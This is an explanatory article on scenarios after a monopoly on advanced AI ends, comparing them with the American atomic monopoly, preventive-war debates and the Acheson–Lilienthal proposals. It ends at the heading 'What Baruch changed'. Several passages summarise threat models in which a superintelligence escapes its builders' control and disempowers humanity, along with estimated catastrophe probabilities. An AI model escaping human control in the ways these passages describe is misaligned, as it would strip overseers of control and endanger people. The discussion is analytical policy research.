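# After a monopoly on advanced AI ends: rival acquisition, a lasting lead or international control

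## What can follow when one power no longer has advanced AI to itself

A monopoly on advanced AI is a period in which only one state or company has AI at a given strategically important level. Most writing on the subject concerns two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most or all of the economically and militarily important thinking that people do. Superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers have to specify which level they mean, because a state could lose its monopoly on AGI within months and still be the only one with superintelligence a year later.

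The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. No state has a settled monopoly on advanced AI in late 2026. American developers lead, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

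### How a monopoly ends

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to other actors through their own research, copying, purchase, open release or theft. These routes differ in who gets the technology and whether the leader finds out.

A rival's own research takes time, though perhaps less than the leader needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, and the follower can also use the leader's models. Theft is quicker, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that at current levels of cybersecurity, developers cannot prevent a state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. They add the condition that the thief must also be good at using and improving what it took. The theft may also stay secret,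 and the leader would then go on behaving as a monopolist after its monopoly had ended.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Any state or private group with enough computers can then run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A developer that sells access can keep the weights and cut off a customer later, so selling spreads the use of a capability more than its possession. The incentive to sell is strong. In a guest passage in Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it becomes more useful when deployed at a larger scale. He made an exception for war, where the seller may strengthen an enemy. A monopolist can also agree to give up sole possession in return for limits that bind everyone.

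It may be hard to say when any of this happens. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and very unevenly across fields. If he is right, one power might lead in cyber operations while another leads in manufacturing, and neither would have a general monopoly to lose.

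While a monopoly on advanced AI lasts, it has one advantage even for outsiders. In the formal model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader that can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time has no reason to rush and chooses safety over speed. When the leader loses that assurance, it also loses the room for caution, so a rival that is catching up can raise the danger well before it has anything to deploy.

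### Three outcomes and the conflicts they invite

After a monopoly on advanced AI ends, or if one never forms, several powers may have the technology, one power may hold a lead that the others cannot close, or the powers may share control of it.

Where the technology spreads, the characteristic conflict is an attack on a rival that is about to catch up. Strategists call this a preventive attack. The attacker moves now because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a pre-emptive attack is aimed at an enemy about to strike. If the rival does catch up, the motive for a preventive attack disappears, but the motive for racing may remain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and finds that under some conditions near parity both race, even though both accept that a mutual race will probably end in catastrophe. Each fears the advantage the other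 would gain by being first more than it fears the catastrophe.

A widening lead gives the follower, rather than the leader, a reason to attack. AI helps to build better AI, so an early lead grows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how laggards might find it practically impossible to catch up for as long as such growth continues. (A lead that economic feedback alone keeps widening is called a decisive economic advantage.) A government that foresees being unable to catch up may decide to act while it can. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) predicts that a state project to build superintelligence would probably provoke adversaries into threatening or undertaking military intervention, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect both sabotage and physical attack. The leader could also threaten rivals until they closed their own AI programmes,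 and might never need to use force.

Under shared control, the dangers come from cheating and from how the other parties respond to it. A state may sign an agreement, prepare in secret, and then race to the forbidden capability before anyone can respond, which is known as breakout. This seems easier with AI than with nuclear technology. A commenter on Grace's post, writing as Larks, pointed out that a state defecting from a nuclear-sharing project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, whereas defecting from a joint AI project might take only a few stolen thumb drives. That understates the need for chips and electricity, but the contrast is fair for know-how. Some fears would remain even if every state complied. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which discusses mechanisms in AI chips that could help states enforce an agreement,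 concedes that rapid shifts in the balance of power could continue under a comprehensive agreement that had solved the other risks.

The outcomes can also follow one another. A leader might pull ahead and then offer its rivals a treaty from a position of strength, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has recommended to the United States. In one scenario from the forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the other powers discover a secret project and force its owner to make it multinational.

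The post's author counts a joint project as one form of a multipolar world and reserves a separate category for existential catastrophe, in which AI destroys or disempowers humanity. The author estimates the probabilities at about 17% for one dominant nation, 25% for a multipolar world and 58% for catastrophe. The first figure combines a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for dominance with a one-in-four chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, which makes one sixth. The second combines a one-third chance that the project tries for a multipolar settlement with a three-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, which makes one quarter. The rest is catastrophe. These inputs are guesses, so the percentages are unreliable. The structure is more useful, because it shows that loss of control over AI can cut short rival acquisition, a lasting lead or international control. Rendall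 and colleagues raise the same worry in the terms of international relations. They suggest that a state with superintelligence might replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped control might be at the top.

### What "stable" means

An arrangement can be stable in the sense that no one gains by attacking, that no one gains by racing faster, or that it survives shocks. Nuclear strategists have long called the first two crisis stability and arms race stability. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks, said the narrowest of three common uses of "strategic stability" refers to these two, according to Carnegie Endowment (2013). Mazarr wants something closer to the third sense from his proposed "Resilient Equilibrium". He would have states disperse and harden their AI infrastructure, watch each other's progress closely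 and prepare their societies to work through disruption, so that a surprise does not turn into a war.

An outcome can have some of these properties without the others. Two nuclear powers that can each retaliate after a first strike have little reason to attack, but they may keep adding warheads for decades. A treaty may end a race and then collapse when inspectors find the first violation. One state's lead might be stable in every respect once no rival could challenge it, but the years in which the state was gaining that lead could be the most dangerous of all.

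A stable outcome can be bad. Game theorists call an outcome stable when no player would do better by changing course alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a race is the "unique stable outcome" when the players are near parity.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a disarming first strike has the same motive to attack as one that is right. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first to develop AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

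### Bostrom's argument

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. The term is broader than world government. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

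Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of human organisation from bands to states to international bodies, and to technology, since an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. He saw benefits, above all an end to arms races. The large drawback was that a bad singleton, unlike a bad state today, would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever.

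Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the other half of the argument by describing how one project might form a singleton. It could do so by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace summarises as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder be able to sustain its position indefinitely. Under either definition, the advantage is a capacity, and a singleton would follow only if its holder chose to use it.

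In this argument, whether one project dominates depends on how far it is ahead of the next and how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years. Suppose the lag is six months. If the transition takes ten years, the follower is close behind throughout and no one dominates. If it takes one month, the leader finishes five months before the follower begins. If progress accelerates during the transition, even a follower that has begun may be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. A very fast transition in which AI speeds up the development of better AI is called an intelligence explosion.

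Walker says in *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on the book, that "quintessentially human considerations" kept the United States from using its atomic monopoly to create a singleton. Bostrom thought a machine would be more likely to use such an advantage, partly because it might lack the risk aversion that makes a government refuse an even bet between hegemony and destruction.

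Christiano wrote in a guest passage that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better technique will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technique makes up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he found conceivable but unlikely. Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, since it might only need to overcome the world's main armies or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano answered that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal.

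This reply is strong if a small private team holds the lead, but much weaker if a state does. A country that starts with a quarter of world output only has to triple its output to match the rest of the world combined, provided the others don't grow. Against a state, the sceptic has to argue instead that the lag is short, that secrets leak, or that economic superiority does not translate into safe military victory.

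Bostrom allowed that a world of several superintelligent powers might later give way to a monopoly. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the eleventh chapter of Bostrom's book, lists two ways this could happen. A second technological transition might give one of the systems a decisive advantage, or the powers might unify by treaty.

### Three doctrines about the future of AI

By 2025 these ideas had become positions that people in governments and companies acted on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts public statements by experts and industry leaders into doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement.

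The dominance doctrine is Bostrom's fast scenario with a state as the leader. It holds that AI will soon do most or all AI research, that any gap between leader and follower will then grow faster and faster, and that the leader can use this gap to build weapons and defences good enough to neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. The doctrine also assumes that the leader's own people can keep the AI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept the forecast of rapid progress but reject that assumption. They expect superintelligence to escape its builders' control, with human extinction or permanent subjugation as the likely result. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or even nearly all human work, but no one gets a weapon that defeats all others, and recognisable economies and rival states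 survive.

The three doctrines imply different priorities. If dominance is correct, a lasting lead matters most and every rival has reason for alarm. If extinction is correct, it hardly matters who wins, and shared limits are in everyone's interest. If replacement is correct, the spread of advanced AI is normal, and its dangers are mostly the familiar ones of economic upheaval, propaganda and concentrated wealth. Amadori and colleagues complicate the case for dominance by arguing that a small group in control of a superintelligence could seize power inside the winning country, which might then lose its constitutional government despite having defeated its rivals.

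The classification helps show which assumption an argument depends on, but people do not always fit it, and those who proposed it admit that many experts hedge. James Fearon, a political scientist, is hard to place. In Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, because the peer could hide, disperse and diversify its weapons and the attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. His argument allows for a very large lead without domination, a possibility that none of the three doctrines describes well.

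### Evidence about something that has not happened

No state has yet lost, kept or shared a monopoly on AGI, so researchers have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence, each with different weaknesses.

Historical cases show how governments acted when the stakes were real, but they are an imperfect match for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with broad civilian uses, but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. Measurements of how fast AI spreads don't rely on analogy, but they describe today's systems, and Rendall and colleagues warn that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Using a lag of some months to predict the lag after an intelligence explosion assumes that the explosion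 wouldn't change it, which is the point in dispute.

Researchers can use formal models to study conditions that have never existed. They have to state how much each side values winning, how likely a catastrophe is and what each side knows, and the conclusions may flip when those assumptions change. Strategic analysis of the kind Fearon practises includes the practical obstacles that models leave out, but relies more on the analyst's judgement. Crisis exercises bring together people with relevant experience and record what they advise. In the RAND exercises reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed that AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is good evidence that the belief affects advice, but it does little to show whether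 the belief is true or what a president would order.

Treaty designs address only whether states could check compliance if they wanted an agreement. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control could verify compliance for AI, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Only states' conduct can show whether they want an agreement, and so far it has been ambiguous. A US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Yet Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has so far behaved as though a single decisive moment were near.

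## The American atomic monopoly and later attempts to stop rivals getting the bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan. For four years American leaders knew that a hostile power was working towards a bomb, but they did not try to stop it by force. Their reasons matter for AI because a future monopolist may not share them.

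### What the monopoly was worth in a war

In the first years, the United States had very few atomic bombs to attack with. The stockpile held two in 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to figures declassified by the Department of Energy (1993). Production then rose quickly. Some works give higher numbers because the official ones stayed secret for more than forty years. The last column below gives an older series printed by Gartner in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

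| Year | Bombs, official count | Total yield, megatons | Bombs, older estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Even the lower count overstates what the Air Force could have delivered. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on how Moscow dealt with the monopoly. The bombers could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad, and a team of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to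 be effective.

The Soviet Union had the stronger ground forces. Its army had an estimated 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising, while American combat forces in Germany amounted to about two divisions. According to a policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some of these estimates were exaggerated, but Western Europe probably could not have been defended even so.

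American planners therefore expected a war much like the Second World War. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces a series of plans in which bombers flying from Britain and other advanced bases would wreck Soviet industry with atomic bombs while the United States mobilised. In May 1949 a military committee under General Harmon concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then approved a war plan that assumed bombing would not stop the Soviet offensives (David Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). So the atomic monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

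The bomb affected Soviet behaviour in peacetime, though less than the Americans hoped. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and dropped his demands on Turkey. But he feared that any concession would invite more pressure, and Holloway finds that the bomb made him both more cautious and less willing to compromise. In June 1948, while the American monopoly still held, Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviets kept the confrontation limited and accepted defeat when the Western powers supplied the city by air. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to the American monopoly, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the possibility of a nuclear response during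 the Berlin crisis.

### How the monopoly ended early

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned a small research effort into a crash programme. The programme finished twenty months after the target date the Soviet government set in 1946, but still years before American intelligence thought likely.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the official forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. In October 1946 analysts expected it between 1950 and 1953. As they did more work, their forecast became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director told Truman, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was only "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The analysts repeated this forecast five days before the Soviet test and again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after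 it.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and an Anglo-American trust had secured control of the foreign sources. Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium. From prewar geological surveys the analysts inferred that the Soviet programme could not grow large, and they estimated its pace from the American project's timetable. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. One clue was that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when total American production was three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal, and this much could have supported production of up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw the figures but judged them incompatible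 with the known ore reserves, and continued to rely on their estimates of the reserves.

Espionage helped too. Burr (2009) estimates that Soviet spies saved the programme a year or two, which is substantial out of four years but doesn't explain the whole error. The Soviets had captured German scientists as well as stolen designs, and they had to build an industry around both. Steury mentions that they also knew for certain after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, an advantage that secrecy could not have denied them.

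The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test almost by luck. On 3 September 1949, a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection network had been operating routinely only since that spring, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 of its earlier alerts. If the network had started a year later, the United States might not have known for some time that its monopoly was over. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

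### The case for preventive war

The argument for attacking first was that a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but a later war in which both had them would be far worse. Some people thought that later war was coming anyway. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann also believed that the world needed a single government to prevent atomic war, and that the Soviet Union stood in its way. Bostrom's singleton is a later, more general version of the idea of a single world authority.

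Scholars still disagree about what Russell advocated. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for an immediate attack from threatening to attack unless the Soviets accepted international control, and separates threats the speaker expects to succeed from those he does not. On this reading, Russell publicly favoured the threat between 1945 and 1947 and expected Moscow to give in. But in a private letter in May 1948, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, is more sympathetic and argues that Russell wanted to threaten war in order to prevent it. Russell made himself harder to defend in 1959, when the BBC asked whether he had advocated preventive war. In the version The Spectator (1996) prints, he answered that it was "entirely true" and that he did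 not repent of it.

The distinction matters more for judging Russell than for judging the policy. A country that makes such a threat commits itself to war if the other side refuses, as Russell accepted in the same interview. He also seems to have been wrong about how the war would go. In 1947 he said it might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin" if the West forced the issue within a year or two, but the officers planning such a war expected to lose Western Europe at the start.

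Von Neumann was less equivocal. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), he urged the United States to build more powerful bombs and use them before the Soviets had any. In 1950 he made his best-known remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" By then the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, so he was no longer arguing to preserve a monopoly.

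Some officers reached the same conclusion from the theory of air power. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers and bombs on the ground. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence and that the country should revise what it counted as aggression. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with these passages bracketed for Truman's attention and did not argue against them. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if given the order. According to Time's *The Five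 Nests*, he later said he had picked the number five out of the air. The Air Force removed him from his post.

Truman rejected preventive war. In a speech reported in the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950), he called it a weapon of dictators, and in his memoirs he wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a policy review of April 1950, listed war as one of four possible courses, alongside isolation, existing policy and a rapid build-up of strength, and recommended the build-up. It also recorded that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviets into agreements. Russell had wanted it to make that threat. Eisenhower also ruled out preventive war in 1954, when some senior officers still thought it realistic.

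### Why no attack came

A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint in the early years. Thirteen weapons and a few dozen aircraft could not have disarmed a country as large as the Soviet Union, especially since, judging by Anderson's invented number, nobody knew where all the targets were. The explanation is weaker for later years, because the stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949 and passed 800 bombs in 1952.

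The Soviet army remained in Europe throughout, so the United States would probably have lost its most important allies if it had attacked the Soviet Union, even after American bombs became plentiful. At the height of the public debate, Time's *War Now?* (1950) argued that the Soviets would take and hold Western Europe, which was worth more to them than every target in Russia that American bombs could destroy.

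Moral and domestic limits are harder to weigh, because leaders have reason to claim that such limits restrained them. Gentile stresses an American ideal of never striking the first blow, which made even advocates of preventive war speak cryptically. Truman privately told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to order another atomic attack but would do so if necessary. His objection was therefore more to starting a war than to using the bomb in one. Preventive war never became official policy. Perkins, following an earlier book, holds that the Pentagon did plan surprise nuclear attacks in these years, but military staffs write plans for wars that no government has decided to fight.

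The mistaken estimates also kept the question from becoming urgent. Officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason to think in the spring of 1949 that they were about to lose their last chance to prevent it. They did not expect a Soviet attack either. The CIA's most consistent message in this period was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to war with the West. After September 1949 everyone knew that the Soviet Union had the bomb. It had only a handful against several hundred American ones, yet the US government still chose not to attack. The mistaken estimates can therefore explain why there was no crisis before the Soviet test, but not why the United States held back afterward.

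The threat to Western Europe seems the strongest of these explanations, since it applied in both 1946 and 1952. But the scruples and the military risks also discouraged a strike, so the case doesn't show what Truman would have done if a strike had been safe. This makes it a weak guide to how a state with superintelligence would act, since such a state might believe it could disarm a rival with little risk.

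### What superiority bought after 1949

The United States responded to the loss of its monopoly by trying to stay ahead. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the country would develop the hydrogen bomb. In April, *NSC 68* warned that the Soviets would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. The military build-up it recommended looked unaffordable until war broke out in Korea in June, and by 1953 the defence budget had tripled.

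A second monopoly, on the hydrogen bomb, was even shorter than the first. The United States tested a full design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a device in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Holloway classes that device as an intermediate type and dates the first true Soviet superbomb to November 1955, which makes the lag three years. The length of a lead depends on what counts as the same weapon, and this will be harder to decide for AI systems, which have no single design to match.

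By 1962 the United States had over 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The United States also had far more ways of delivering them, but its lead brought only modest political gains.

Historians disagree about whether the end of the monopoly helped to cause the Korean War. Burr believes the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, and points out that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until 28 December 1949, a month before Stalin agreed to help. The timing favours Holloway, though even a small arsenal could have emboldened Stalin. The bomb certainly mattered later in 1950, when Chinese leaders who favoured entering the war argued that their Soviet ally's bomb would deter the United States from using its own.

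The United States found its nuclear arsenal hard to use in Korea because there were few good targets, allies objected, and bombing China risked a wider war. Eisenhower later said that his nuclear threats had brought about the armistice of 1953, but evidence from Russian archives suggests that Stalin's death was the main cause. Eisenhower nonetheless concluded that such threats worked, and made them against China in 1955 and 1958 over islands near Taiwan. Both crises ended peacefully, but it isn't clear that the threats were the reason, since Mao was probably making a political point rather than trying to seize the islands.

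The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev drew a similar lesson from equally poor evidence. He threatened Britain and France with missiles during the Suez crisis of 1956, and when they withdrew under American financial pressure, he concluded that bluffing worked. From 1958 he set deadlines for the Western powers to give up their rights in Berlin. The Soviet Union's much weaker nuclear forces may have helped to deter him from carrying out these ultimatums, though not from issuing them. The setback over Berlin and American nuclear superiority then gave him a motive for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. He withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

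American nuclear superiority never made a first strike safe. In the 1950s American bombers might have destroyed a large part of the Soviet force, and each side had an incentive to strike first if war looked certain. But neither believed it could escape retaliation. Political leaders on both sides thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe and knew that their rivals thought so too. Holloway regards this shared knowledge as an important restraint when the military balance encouraged striking first, but it took years and several dangerous crises to develop.

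### Attacks on other nuclear programmes

The Soviet case is a single example, and an unusual one, because the rival was a great power with a huge army. Later cases took place under different conditions.

China is the closest parallel. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, though they were willing to explore joint action with the Soviets. China tested its first bomb the following month. The United States could probably have stopped this hostile government from getting the bomb, at least for a few years. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China could not strike American territory, so neither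 a lack of bombs nor fear of direct retaliation can fully explain the decision.

Israel has been much more willing to attack. Its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and a reactor in eastern Syria in September 2007. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq turned to a large secret enrichment programme, whose extent became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, bombing can drive a programme underground and give the outside world "a false sense of security".

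In June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran, including its nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of those sites. Iran replied with missile attacks on Israel. Israeli officials called the war pre-emptive, but doc.surf's wiki article *Preventive war* classes it as preventive because the threat was further in the future. The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear programme but also made it harder to monitor. In the months that followed, international inspectors could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

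*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A list of attacks alone would leave out China in 1964. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and they would accept substantial harm to themselves to prevent this. According to an article on the political science site Good Authority, based on the same data, states were much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country's programme than a democracy's.

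The Soviet Union under Stalin fits this profile well, but nobody attacked it. Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, it could have overrun a continent in retaliation. A statistical finding based on countries like those three may therefore not hold between great powers, which is the case that matters most for AI. Attacks are also rare, as Fuhrmann acknowledges in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so a few different decisions could change the results. One can safely conclude from the data only that governments consider such attacks more often than they make them, and that their view of the rival's intentions matters a great deal.

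### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Some of this history does not depend on the physics of the bomb. Even a leader's best analysts can overestimate its lead, and they may discount good evidence that conflicts with an assumption they trust. A rival benefits from just knowing that something is possible. Clever people can persuade themselves to recommend a war that the soldiers don't know how to win. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of nuclear policy from 1944 to 1951, concludes that policymaking on such a technology may look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy, and the record of the monopoly supports this. Negotiations over international control also failed during these years.

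However, AI differs greatly from the bomb, and some of the differences make a monopoly harder to keep while others make it easier. Soviet spies stole designs, but Soviet industry then spent years producing the plutonium. The stolen weights of an AI model are a finished product, so an AI monopoly could end in an afternoon. Bombing would also achieve less against a rival that had copies of the weights elsewhere, although the large data centres needed to train new models are harder to hide or replace than those copies.

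The United States could tell that its monopoly had ended because a nuclear explosion scatters radioactive dust across an ocean. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Companies publish test results and sell their products, so outsiders know far more about ordinary AI progress than the CIA knew about Soviet reactors. But a developer can keep its best system secret, and a rival government would worry about that system.

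A lead in AI might compound, with each advance speeding the next, whereas the American lead in bombs did not, and lost much of its value once the Soviets could retaliate. If an AI lead did compound, the follower could not count on the gradual drift towards stalemate that followed 1949, and the leader might be able to strike first safely, which the United States never could.

The American government owned every atomic bomb, Truman kept them out of military hands in peacetime, and few officials knew how many there were. But private companies now develop the most capable AI, and they have investors, foreign customers and commercial reasons to release what they build. A president might want to preserve a monopoly while a company was selling the technology to foreign customers. A rival considering an attack would have to decide whether a data centre serving civilians was a military target, and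 whether the host government controlled the company running it.

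## The Baruch Plan: how international control was proposed and why it failed

While American officers planned how to use the atomic monopoly in a war, other officials worked out how to give it up. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to put the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under an international authority and eventually to dispose of the American bombs. The plan failed within a year, but it remains the closest precedent for a leader in AI offering to share control.

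Some scientists had wanted the offer to come sooner. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations before the bomb was finished. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that the lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and in December Stalin agreed to a UN commission on the subject.

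### Ownership instead of inspection

The State Department needed a proposal for the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted most of their report. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, began with the most obvious scheme, in which nations renounce the bomb and inspectors check that they comply.

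The consultants unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what an operator intended. A single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students, and few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the technology and might not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Above all, a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

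The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and plants that could be used to make a bomb. States and companies could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any government found enriching uranium would be in violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do research, including on explosives, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to deceive it.

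This seemed feasible because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium controlled everything made from it. The consultants conceded that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also put some faith in denaturing, adding another isotope to nuclear fuel so that it would work in a power station but not a bomb. They admitted that a capable state could reverse the process, and other scientists attacked the idea almost at once. In April the government convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing gave (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946), but the method never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for.

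A host government could still send troops into the authority's plants. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the system collapsed. A seizure would be unmistakable, and the other powers would have time to respond, if necessary by arming themselves. The consultants did not claim that the scheme could make breakout impossible.

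### What Baruch changed

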